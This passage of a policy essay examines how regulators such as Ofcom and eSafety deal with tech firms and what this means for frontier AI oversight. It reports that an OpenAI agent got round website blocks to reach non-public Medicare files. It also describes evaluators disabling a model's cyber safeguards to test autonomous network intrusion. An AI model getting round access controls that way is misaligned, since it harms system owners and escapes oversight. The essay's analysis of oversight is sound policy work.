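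Ofcom argues, plausibly, that confidentiality encourages companies to speak candidly, but the same rule can also hide how well Ofcom is doing its own job. In July 2026 someone asked how much it had collected in fines from overseas companies, and offered to accept a broad range. Ofcom refused on 18 August under section 393. Seven weeks later Oliver Griffiths, who leads its online safety group, gave a House of Lords committee the total for all companies. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, said that only two providers had paid, a total of £135,000 out of more than £7 million. Parliament could evidently get a kind of information that an ordinary citizen could not.

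### Earlier warnings and faster fixes

Supervision can fix a problem long before an investigation would end. Ofcom thought that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had understated the service's risks in its illegal content risk assessment. Ofcom had grounds for enforcement action but gave Snap a final chance to correct the assessment. Ofcom (2026) reported in January that Snap had improved it.

Smaller services have also changed without being fined. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's commentary *UK and EU ramp up online safety enforcement*, two file-sharing sites began checking uploads against fingerprints of known child abuse images, and Ofcom closed its investigations. Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026) credits a special taskforce with changes at nine more sites that hosted material such as graphic violence or encouragement of suicide. Two introduced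 age checks, and the other seven blocked visitors from the UK. Blocking protects UK users only while the block works, and it doesn't protect users elsewhere.

Contact can also give a regulator advance warning. After Ofcom publicly demanded better protection for children in March 2026, five services promised to tell it whenever they updated a risk assessment before making a significant change. Ofcom (2026) pointed out when it announced the promises in May that the Act does not require such notice. In October Ofcom (2026) began investigating whether Meta had properly assessed the risks of one such change, a new feature called Instagram Instants, before launching it.

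Persuasion also had limited effect when companies were asked to protect children. Snap, Meta and Roblox agreed to new measures against grooming, but TikTok and YouTube made no significant commitments to reduce harmful content in children's feeds, according to Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online*. Ofcom opened an investigation into TikTok in July. Its August account of supervision mentions that case but none against YouTube. Ofcom may have had stronger evidence about TikTok, but confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to tell.

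### How contact can produce deference

A regulator that depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to punish it, even if every official wants to protect the public. Suppose the information a company volunteers is worth 10 a year to the regulator, and the regulator could get information worth 4 a year through its legal powers alone. If the company responds to a fine by volunteering nothing for three years, the regulator loses 3 × (10 − 4) = 18. It will then overlook any breach unless punishing it is worth at least 18. If its legal powers produced information worth 9 a year, it would lose only 3 and could punish much smaller breaches.

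Private settlements carry a different risk. In May 2026, Ofcom accepted commitments from X after what Griffiths called "intensive engagement" (Ofcom, 2026). X promised to review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. It also agreed to block British access to accounts run by banned terrorist organisations and to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

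These commitments are public and specific, which makes them better than most informal promises. But X could meet both targets and still review some reports slowly. If it reviewed 85% of reports in five hours on average, it could take an average of more than five days to review the rest. The targets also measure how quickly X reviews a report, not whether it makes the right decision. Tell MAMA, a group that monitors anti-Muslim hatred, welcomed the deal but said the test was what X delivered.

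Officials who negotiate a settlement have a reason to present it as a success, so ideally someone else should check the results. Ofcom (2026) announced that X had sent its first quarterly report in October. Ofcom had also promised to analyse on a large scale, itself, how quickly and effectively platforms, including X, deal with such content.

A regulator can also come to judge a company by what the company tells it. In November 2026 Ofcom fined Meta £450,000 for giving inaccurate answers to five questions in two formal requests, sent in July 2024 and June 2025. Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with statutory requests for information* (2026) says its staff had to spend extra time finding the errors and verifying the data. The questions concerned business messaging, and Ofcom imposed the fine under communications law rather than the Online Safety Act. Still, officials have even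 less reason to rely on what a company tells them in a meeting if it gets formal answers wrong when it can be fined for them.

Ofcom tests some platforms itself. It used its own accounts to examine X and Grok in February and March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of regulation. In August it did the same on Instagram, Facebook, X and Telegram (Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026)). Such tests show what a user sees, but not what the company knew or which safeguards it considered and rejected.

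### Whom Ofcom has investigated and fined

In September 2025 the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, wrote to Ofcom's chief executive about Meta's chatbots. Meta had just changed its rules on how the chatbots talked to teenagers, after a Reuters investigation. The charity argued that an adequate risk assessment, due in July, would have caught the problem. The charity's *Meta’s AI products and compliance with the Online Safety Act* (2025) adds that none of Ofcom's more than 40 investigations by then had targeted a large service, because Ofcom had relied on its "supervisory relationship" with large firms.

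Ofcom has since opened several investigations into large companies, but its fines have been against other companies. By 6 October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers. The largest fine that Ofcom and legal commentators report was £1.35 million, against 8579 LLC, an operator of adult websites (Antoniou, 2026, *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement*). Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* for June 2026 lists four more of the fined providers, and Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA?* covers the earliest cases. The table groups the main cases by type of company.

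| Company or service | Type | Ofcom's action under the Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| 8579 LLC, AVS, Kick Online Entertainment, Youngtek, First Time Videos and two others | Pornography providers | Fines from £80,000 to about £1.35 million, mainly for missing age checks |
| Unnamed provider | Suicide forum | Fine of £950,000 |
| 4chan | Message board | Fines of £540,000 |
| Itai Tech | "Nudify" service | Fine |
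| Im.ge | Image hosting | Fine of £20,000 |
| Telegram | Large messaging service | Investigation opened in the first half of 2026 |
| Aylo | Owner of Pornhub | Investigation opened in September 2026 |
| X | Large social media company | Investigation opened in January 2026 and narrowed in October |
| TikTok | Large social media company | Investigation opened in July 2026 |
| Meta | Large social media company | Investigation opened in October 2026 |

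Ofcom has mostly fined small companies, from which fines are hardest to collect. Most of these companies are overseas, and many have not paid. Ofcom cannot ask a court to block a service just because it owes a fine. Griffiths expects large firms to be more likely to pay, since they usually have assets in Britain that a court could seize.

### Compliance or leniency

The number of fines a regulator issues does not show how strict it is. Suppose a regulator supervises 50 large services and fines two of them in a year. If only two broke the law, it has done its job, but if 40 did, it has let 38 go unpunished. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how often companies break the rules, without relying on the companies or on the regulator's list of cases.

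Ofcom's own statements make full compliance an unlikely explanation. Bunting told MPs in 2025 that probably no firm fully complied with the Act. In August 2026 the supervision directors wrote that many of the larger, well-resourced companies were "not yet doing enough".

Large cases also take time. Ofcom could enforce the first duties only from March 2025, and it is much easier to prove that a pornography site has no age check than that a global platform has assessed its risks badly. A large company can fight a case in court for years. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, told the same MPs about a fine of about £7 million that he had imposed on the facial recognition company Clearview AI soon after taking office in 2022. He did not expect the case to finish within his five-year term, and he thought that pursuing platforms too aggressively would leave his office tied up in litigation.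 This is a sensible way to choose cases, but it can protect companies that are willing to go to court.

Ofcom treated X more gently than smaller pornography providers that had fixed a similar problem. Youngtek introduced age checks after Ofcom found it in breach, but Ofcom still fined it £600,000. In September 2026, Ofcom fined another pornography provider £730,000 even though it had started checking ages (Ofcom, 2026). During its Grok investigation, Ofcom discovered that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes see pornography on X that was supposed to be restricted to adults. X fixed this immediately. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom then stopped examining X's duties to children, without deciding whether X had broken them, to concentrate on illegal content.

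The cases differ because the two pornography providers lacked the required age checks, whereas X's checks failed only under specific conditions. Ofcom also closed the cases against the two file-sharing sites without a fine, so it does not reserve leniency for large companies. It may reopen the question of X's duties to children. But because it made no finding, parents don't know whether X broke the law, and other platforms can't tell whether a similar flaw would lead to a fine.

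In Ireland, supervisors have also passed cases to investigators. Coimisiún na Meán's *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) says that the Irish media regulator opened both cases in May because of reviews by its platform supervision team, as well as complaints. Regular contact therefore need not prevent formal action, though neither case had led to a penalty when the regulator announced them.

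### eSafety's notices and court cases

Australia's eSafety has relied more on public reporting. It cannot directly enforce the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, but it can require companies to explain how they meet them and seek a penalty if a company doesn't answer properly. From August 2022 it sent such notices to companies including Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Twitter, mostly about child sexual exploitation. It then published summaries of their answers, so outsiders could compare what the companies said they were doing.

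Twitter, by then called X, left some questions blank and gave incomplete or inaccurate answers to others. eSafety fined it A$610,500 in October 2023 and gave Google, whose answers were also inadequate, a formal warning. X did not pay, and argued in court that the notice no longer applied because Twitter Inc. had ceased to exist when it merged into X Corp. The Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024, and X lost its appeal in July 2025. In February 2025 eSafety also fined Telegram A$957,780 for answering a notice roughly 160 days after the deadline.

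eSafety did worse when it tried to control content worldwide. In April 2024 it asked the Federal Court to make X hide video of a stabbing in a Sydney church from users everywhere. X had already blocked the posts for Australian users. The court granted a temporary order but refused to extend it in May, and eSafety dropped the case in June.

These actions show that eSafety was willing to confront large companies, but the penalties over the notices were for poor answers rather than for failing to protect children. Prompt, accurate answers are worth enforcing because later cases may depend on them, though a company could answer every question truthfully and still run an unsafe service.

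### Two regulators at the same bank

American banking offers a way to compare two regulators looking at the same company, which online safety seldom does. State and federal regulators take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, and both rate a bank's condition on the same scale. Which regulator comes next depends largely on the calendar, so neither can choose to examine the banks only when they are healthy.

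*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks as they alternated examinations. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported more bad assets and lower profits under federal examiners, which suggests that stricter examination made them admit more of their losses.

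In states where state regulators were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid their government support. The researchers attributed the difference in leniency mainly to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy, and partly to differences in resources. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks.

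This is strong evidence that a company's verdict under the same rules can depend on who examines it. The study compared regulators rather than new and experienced staff, so it gives no evidence that long contact makes an individual examiner more lenient. It therefore supports adding a second, independent examiner more than it supports rotating staff within one agency. Officials may also be lenient because they care about jobs in their area, and a government that wants its AI industry to grow could put similar pressure on its own testers.

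### Company staff who certify for the state

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further than supervision. It lets some employees of aircraft makers approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it could not hire enough engineers to do all the work itself. Those at Boeing drew their salaries from the company but represented the FAA in this role.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. After an 18-month investigation, the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

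The investigators found that delegation had failed at several points. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own specialists, who wanted better protection for the aircraft's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart.

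The inquiry studied a case already known to have gone wrong, so it cannot show how often delegation fails. Airliners had become very safe over decades in which the FAA delegated much of this work. But the inquiry did find that company employees kept information from the regulator, and that the regulator overruled staff who had found a problem without the company's help. More access to Boeing's records might have solved the first of these problems, but not the second.

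### Access that a developer can withdraw

The British and American AI testing institutes also depend on companies for access to models, but they employ their own evaluators. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that several of them had still not given the British institute pre-release access. In August the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under which it would receive major new models before and after release, conduct joint research and suggest safety improvements.

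The American announcement did not say who would decide what to publish, or what would happen if a company refused access to a particular model. Britain's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, published in July 2025, is explicitly voluntary and not legally binding. An institute with only such an agreement cannot order a developer to cooperate or fine it for refusing. The institute can test the public version later, or tell ministers and the public about the refusal.

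The institutes have varied in what they publish. In May 2024 the British institute reported results for five models without naming them. By the end of that year the British and American institutes had published joint reports on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The American body had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, the latest report from Britain's AI Security Institute, published on 1 December 2026, is the best evidence that voluntary access can produce uncomfortable findings. Evaluators disabled three OpenAI models' safeguards against cyberattacks and tested the models on a simulated company network. They had designed the network with security in mind and had not deliberately left a way in.

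GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a test network in all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No security team defended the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The result therefore measures a dangerous capability rather than what an ordinary user can do with the public version. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

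Governments want cooperation from AI developers because it lets them test models without safeguards. An outsider with an ordinary account would have had to get round the safeguards first, and would have struggled to tell whether the model lacked an ability or the safeguards were blocking it. The institute could also publish a result that would worry many of OpenAI's customers.

But the institute's accompanying blog post supports OpenAI's own "Critical" cyber rating for both Astra models, so the result did not contradict the company. OpenAI may even benefit from proof that its models are powerful. The arrangement would face a harder test if the institute found that a developer's safeguards did not work or that the developer's own risk assessment was wrong, especially just before a profitable release. The public also cannot judge voluntary access from published reports alone, because a developer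 that expects a bad result can decline the test.

### Logs, rotation and compulsory access

A contact log is the cheapest safeguard. A regulator or testing body could publish the date of each meeting, the company, who attended and the general subject, delaying publication if a product is still secret. This would have answered Onwurah's question without revealing what anyone said. In Britain, Parliament might have to clarify section 393 to allow it. A log would also show whether companies get far more meetings than charities do, as Corporate Europe Observatory found when it investigated the drafting of the EU code.

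A regulator's meeting log should also record what the regulator asked for, what the company agreed to, the deadline and whether the company kept its promise, because a list of meetings can't show whether an official was firm or deferential. Ofcom has already published most of this for X's commitments on hate and terrorist content. Publishing these details routinely would make it harder for either side to forget a promise. It might also make companies more cautious in meetings, so a regulator could leave out early, exploratory talks and record only formal requests and promises.

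Rotation takes more time, because new examiners have to learn a developer's systems. A body with ten examiners and five developers could assign two examiners to each developer and replace one of them every year. Nobody would stay with a developer for more than two years, and each new examiner would work with someone who already had a year's experience there. But the newcomer might adopt the colleague's view of the company. The bank study suggests adding an outside check, such as having another country's institute repeat a sample of the tests without seeing the first results.

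Compulsory access most directly addresses regulators' fear of losing information. In November 2026 the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, called for regulators to have stronger technical skills and powers to examine platforms and AI systems independently. She argued that company policies and assurances are not enough to establish whether safeguards work, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*. If a regulator had such powers, a company could no longer retaliate for a fine by cutting off all access. The EU's AI Office already has the power to obtain access to models for testing.

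Legal powers are of little use if the regulator does not use them or cannot check the information it receives. Meta gave its inaccurate answers to Ofcom in response to legally binding requests. After TikTok and YouTube declined to make significant changes to children's feeds, Ofcom was still only exploring how to use its new inspection powers, according to Slaughter and May. A regulator can have strong powers that companies do not expect it to use, as with the Australian agencies that Ayres and Braithwaite called "benign big guns".

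A legal order can make a developer hand over a model, test records and incident reports, but it is less likely to make an engineer explain frankly which result is most worrying. A law could require developers to provide the models and records, and leave further explanations and joint research to voluntary agreement. A developer that stopped cooperating would then slow the evaluators' work but could not prevent them from testing the model.

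## What would carry over to frontier AI oversight

Online safety regulators have had years to form habits in dealing with large technology companies. Those habits could carry over to frontier AI oversight if governments assign it to an online safety agency, if staff from such an agency move to a new AI oversight body, or if lawmakers copy the design of online safety laws. So far, the legal design has spread the most.

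### Agencies, staff and legal templates

Australia has given its online safety agency, eSafety, some responsibility for AI, but not for frontier risks. eSafety's rules already cover companion chatbots. In July 2026, ministers also listed the digital duty of care among their AI safety priorities (Fraser, 2026). But in November, the government announced a separate regulator for frontier AI. Britain divides the work similarly. Ofcom investigated X over sexualised images made by Grok, while the AI Security Institute tests frontier models. The European Commission comes closest to a single agency, because it enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms and, through its AI Office, the AI Act against developers.

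There is little sign that staff have brought habits from online safety regulators into AI oversight. The best-known outside recruits to the British and American testing bodies came from AI developers, and there seems to be no public record of a sizeable group arriving from Ofcom or eSafety. The testing bodies are therefore more likely to adopt the outlook of developers than that of online safety officials.

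Australia could still turn out differently, because it has to find skilled testers quickly. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked "Where are those people in the plan?" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). eSafety would be an obvious place to recruit from, and its leadership is changing. *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reported in October that the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, was leaving and that a committee might take over her role.

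Some legal models from online regulation have carried over to AI. The EU's AI code, like its earlier disinformation code, asks companies to sign voluntary commitments. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) proposes a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, similar to the duties that online safety law places on platforms. Australian officials have suggested a criminal offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. But Australia has not copied the industry-drafted code for AI. It announced its frontier AI regulator in the same month that Parliament voted to replace the industry codes for online safety.

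Developers' own voluntary policies are another template. Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 worried that these policies, such as Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, would set the agenda for regulation. The EU code now requires developers of the most advanced models to write a safety framework, and Australia plans to require one too. This may be good policy, since a regulator can hold a company to a published framework. It also means that the industry designed part of frontier oversight before any regulator existed.

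### How the two fields differ

A practice that works for social media may fail for frontier AI. The table compares the two industries on the features that matter most to the relationship between regulator and company.

| Feature | Online safety | Frontier AI | What the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | More than 100,000 under the British Act | A handful | Both cooperation and capture |
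| Visibility of harm | Users, parents and charities often see it | The developer may be the only one to see warning signs | Capture |
| Speed of detection | Fast for a missing age check, slow for a poor risk assessment | Often depends on the developer reporting | Capture |
| Dependence on company expertise | Considerable, though test accounts reveal a lot | Very high, especially before release | Both cooperation and capture |
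| Cost of a late response | Harm usually builds up case by case | Harm could be sudden and irreversible | Early use of legal powers |

Because there are so few frontier AI companies, regulators will deal with the same ones repeatedly, which supports both cooperation and capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adds that the state can keep track of a small number of firms without a massive increase in its capacity. Dickinson argues that capture is more likely where innovation is rapid, industry knows much more than its regulator, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Frontier AI has all three features.

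An incident in Australia shows how much detection can depend on the developer. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got round blocks on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached public and non-public files, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The agent obtained no personal details. According to So's *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026), OpenAI reported the breach in September, about three months later, in an email to a generic public inbox.

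Although the government owned the website, it learned of the breach from the company. In online safety, by contrast, a parent who sees a harmful video can complain the same day. As the repeated game showed, slow detection weakens a company's reason to comply, and here the company also had a large influence on how long detection took. OpenAI did eventually report, so the case does not show that developers always hide incidents. It also does not show how many incidents go unreported.

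A regulator with little expertise of its own gains the most from talking frankly with a developer's engineers, but it is also the least able to notice what they leave out. The British committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, which makes it even harder for Britain to insist on these things.

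Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid starts with persuasion, which takes time, so the harm caused by a late response matters. Suppose persuading a company takes six months, while ordering it to act at once causes 10 units of harm through litigation and disruption. If a badly designed feed does 1 unit of harm a month, waiting causes 6 units, and persuasion is the better choice. If a frontier model has a 1% chance each month of causing 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm from waiting is about 60 units, and the regulator should give the order.

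The result depends heavily on that 1%. At 0.1%, the loss from waiting is again only about 6. The developer usually has the best evidence about the true figure and a commercial reason to argue for a low one. A regulator can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which test results will trigger an order, so it doesn't have to settle the probability during a dispute. It can also order a temporary restriction while the two sides talk.

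Together, these differences favour close technical contact with developers but make it riskier to rely on their goodwill. Frontier oversight needs faster reporting and earlier use of compulsory powers than has been usual in online safety regulation.

### Why nuclear operators policed one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is the most encouraging precedent for relying on industry to oversee itself. American utilities founded it in 1979, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. It inspects and grades each plant, using teams that include staff from other plants. It shares the grades privately with the utilities' chief executives, so a chief executive whose plant does badly has to face peers who know it.

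The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes why the companies cooperated. An accident at the worst plant could turn the public and the government against every plant, so even the best operator had reason to care how the others behaved.

Each AI developer has a financial stake in its rivals' safety. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance a year of causing an incident so serious that governments halt all five, and that a halt costs each developer $10 billion. Each developer then has about a 7.8% chance a year of being halted because of a rival, an expected loss of roughly $780 million. Peer review that halved the rivals' risk would cut that loss by about $380 million a year, which is ample reason for a developer to lend engineers to review its rivals and to accept review in return.

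If governments punished only the company responsible, the saving would disappear. Rivals might even profit from the incident by winning that company's customers. In practice, governments have done something in between. After the incidents with OpenAI's agents, the European Commission questioned several developers, and Australia proposed duties for every frontier company wanting to operate there. AI developers are therefore hostages of each other to some extent, though the shared consequence so far has been more regulation, which is much milder than a halt.

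Other conditions are less favourable. Nuclear utilities mostly did not compete for the same customers, so they had little reason to fear spying by engineers from other plants. An engineer from a rival AI developer could learn very valuable training methods. Ball also warns that developers who share safety information directly may break competition law, and suggests that a government or private body act as intermediary. Such a body could employ the reviewers itself and pass on lessons without naming the company they came from.

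The nuclear institute also had a regulator behind it that could shut down a plant. The British committee lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment as one of ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. Peer review without a regulator that has such powers would look more like Responsible Care. The nuclear evidence also comes from one industry in one country, and plants became safer for several reasons, including stricter rules after Three Mile Island. This evidence supports adding peer review to public supervision, but gives little reason to expect peer review to work as a substitute.

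### What studies of industry influence can measure

Research on industry influence on AI policy has described how companies try to shape rules better than it has measured how often they succeed. Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly American experts online in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found them through lists of AI policy experts, web searches and referrals. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible mechanisms of influence and asked which mattered most and whether they could add others. Two researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

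The experts' answers help to explain why agenda-setting came up so often. They described companies choosing the measures by which others would judge their safety, and steering debate towards technical details that outsiders struggle to contest. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The staffer also suggested that large companies sometimes support regulation that writes their existing practice into law, because complying costs them little and competitors have to catch up. eSafety's Commissioner made a similar point about the search engine code.

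Information overload, the problem that Wagner found in American pollution rules, came up in only one of the 17 interviews. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined it more directly in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten American federal agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and some other files. They used a language model to find the evidence each comment cited, and checked its output against 101 comments they had annotated by hand.

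Businesses cited less evidence than other groups did in comments of the same length. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

This is evidence against one simple version of the theory, in which companies overwhelm agencies with technical references. It is weaker evidence about the slow build-up of material that Wagner described, because the researchers removed appended reports and did not study private meetings. A company can also influence an agency without citing anything, by describing the results of its own unpublished tests. The study also did not measure how officials used what commenters supplied. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies'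 references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

Birhane and colleagues (2026) described 27 mechanisms of industry influence in a study that used 100 news articles. Investigators can use a list like this to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how common each mechanism is, because journalists do not report on a random sample of decisions.

Suppose officials make 1,000 decisions and industry improperly shifts 50 of them. Journalists report on 25 of these, because they make good stories, and on ten of the other 950. About 71% of the reported decisions would then show improper influence, compared with 5% of all decisions. Coverage can also make influence look rarer than it is, because journalists may have nothing to report when companies prevent a rule before anyone proposes it.

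Expert opinion has a related weakness, because experts know about the decisions they worked on and the stories that circulate in their field. Several may have the same story in mind. Two interviewees, for example, independently raised the case of Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act. The number of interviews that mention a problem shows how widely experts share the concern, not how often the problem occurs. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, but that does not make it 15 times as common as information overload.

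To measure how often capture occurs, researchers would need to list decisions before anyone knew how they turned out. For each decision, they would need to know what officials favoured before meeting the company, what the company asked for, and what the agency did, and they would need an independent judgement of what the public interest required. A frontier AI regulator could make this possible by keeping its staff's first recommendations and releasing them after a few years. Any pattern would still be slow to appear because there would be few decisions to study.

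### Three designs for frontier oversight

Governments can choose a design before that research is done. Three proposals divide the work between industry and the state in very different ways: Australia's plan for a frontier regulator, Ball's plan for private certifiers, and a plan by OpenAI's leaders for limits on AI capability.

| Proposal | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who can override industry |
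|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's frontier regulator | Government and Parliament, with each company writing its own safety framework | The Australian AI Safety Institute | The new regulator, through penalties |
| Ball's private governance | Private bodies that the government authorises | The same private bodies, under government oversight | The private body for companies that opt in, and the government through its control over that body |
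| Capability limits | Developers, by agreement | Undecided | Nobody outside industry, unless governments make the limits law |

### Australia's six duties

Australia relied on voluntary AI standards until recently. In August 2025 its Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, recommended against mandatory guardrails in an interim report. On 15 July 2026 the government promised mandatory standards and created an Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department to coordinate their design, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026). The Medicare breach had already happened, but the government did not yet know about it.

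On 10 November the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies. They would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and reduce serious risks from their models;
- notify the government of incidents quickly;
- allow independent assessments of their models;
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
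- adapt as standards and technology change.

The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would assess the models, while the regulator would impose penalties. Because the institute would not decide whether to punish a developer, it could more easily stay on good terms with one, and a developer angry about a fine would have less reason to stop talking to the institute's engineers. But the regulator would then depend on the institute for its facts, so it would need a right to see the institute's full results, including any doubts that staff left out of a published summary.

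The institute's place in government could also make it lenient. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton, the ministers responsible for it, promoted AI as a way to attract investment and lift productivity. This gives the institute's department a reason to be lenient, much like that of the American state bank examiners. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, told reporters that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, for example by attracting the computing power used to train models. Joining would give Australia more leverage over developers, but also more to lose by annoying them.

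In October a parliamentary committee proposed using this leverage openly, by making early access to new models for security agencies a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. These experts could learn of a breach in days rather than months. Working beside the company's staff would also expose them to cultural capture, so the government should rotate them and pay them itself, unlike the FAA with its representatives at Boeing.

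OpenAI has said it will work with the government on drafting the law, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory incident reporting. A company that supports a duty in principle can still weaken it in the details. The planned standards would cover "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with developers' intentions, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Developers know best what they intended, so this definition could let them decide what they have to report. A rule that also listed observable events, such as an agent entering a system without permission, would leave them less discretion.

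When the government announced the plan, it had not set the size of the penalties or a date for the bill, and it was still promising consultation. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported that the committee delivered its final report later in November, with more than 40 recommendations. Much of industry's opportunity to influence the law is therefore still to come. But developers will be responding to the government's draft, whereas in online safety the industry associations wrote the first draft themselves.

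The duty to publish a framework leaves more power with the companies. If each developer's framework sets its own level of acceptable risk, the regulator may be able to punish companies only for breaking their own promises. This could leave cautious companies more exposed to penalties, because they will have promised more. The British committee takes the firmer position that government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. Australia could apply this principle by setting minimum legal requirements for the frameworks.

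### Private certifiers

Ball would keep the state further from the details. The government would authorise private bodies to check whether frontier developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from tort liability, meaning lawsuits for damages, when customers misuse their models. This safe harbour would cover only part of the law. Several bodies would compete, so that governments could compare different technical standards and methods of checking.

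Ball argues that a state regulator can be captured too, and that a central one would adapt too slowly. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that public bodies are inherently independent. The bank regulators Kwak describes were public officials, and so were the patent examiners who favoured their future employers. With several certifiers, a company also cannot secure weak rules for the whole industry by winning over a single office.

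But competition also creates a danger, because developers choose who checks them. If five developers share three certifiers, at least one certifier has no more than one client, and any strict certifier may lose much of its income to a lenient rival. Ball recognises the risk of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards, but these put the burden back on the government, which has to judge whether a private body is doing its job.

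Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled how a government could pay private regulators to be strict. In their model, companies must hire a private regulator, whereas Ball's scheme is voluntary. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good tests, and companies see that choice before deciding how careful to be.

Paying regulators a bounty for every unsafe company they catch fails because good tests deter unsafe conduct, which leaves no unsafe companies to catch. In the model, good tests cost a regulator 1 for each company it oversees. Even with a bounty of 3, a regulator with good tests faces careful companies, so it earns no bounty and loses 1 per company, while a regulator with useless tests earns 0. Regulators therefore stop investing in good tests, and companies stop being careful.

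Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe conduct they should have caught. With the same numbers, a good regulator now earns 3 − 1 = 2. A bad one attracts unsafe companies and earns nothing if the government always discovers the failure. If the government discovers a share *f* of failures, the bad regulator earns 3(1 − *f*) on average, so a regulator earns more with good tests only if *f* is above one-third.

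The government therefore needs good evaluators of its own, even though private governance might seem to make them unnecessary. Bova and colleagues make the same point, but they also find that when the danger is uncertain, a market of private regulators balances risk against excessive regulation better than direct government regulation does. Their simulations use 50 regulators and 50 companies, far more than frontier AI has. With five developers, a single private deal could disrupt the whole market.

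Ball's scheme also depends on how much developers fear lawsuits. A company that expects to win in court has little reason to accept strict checks in exchange for protection from them. If courts became tougher on developers, more would join, but the public would also give up more by granting the protection.

### Limits that developers set for themselves

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

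A limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N words that actually come next in a passage, its perplexity is

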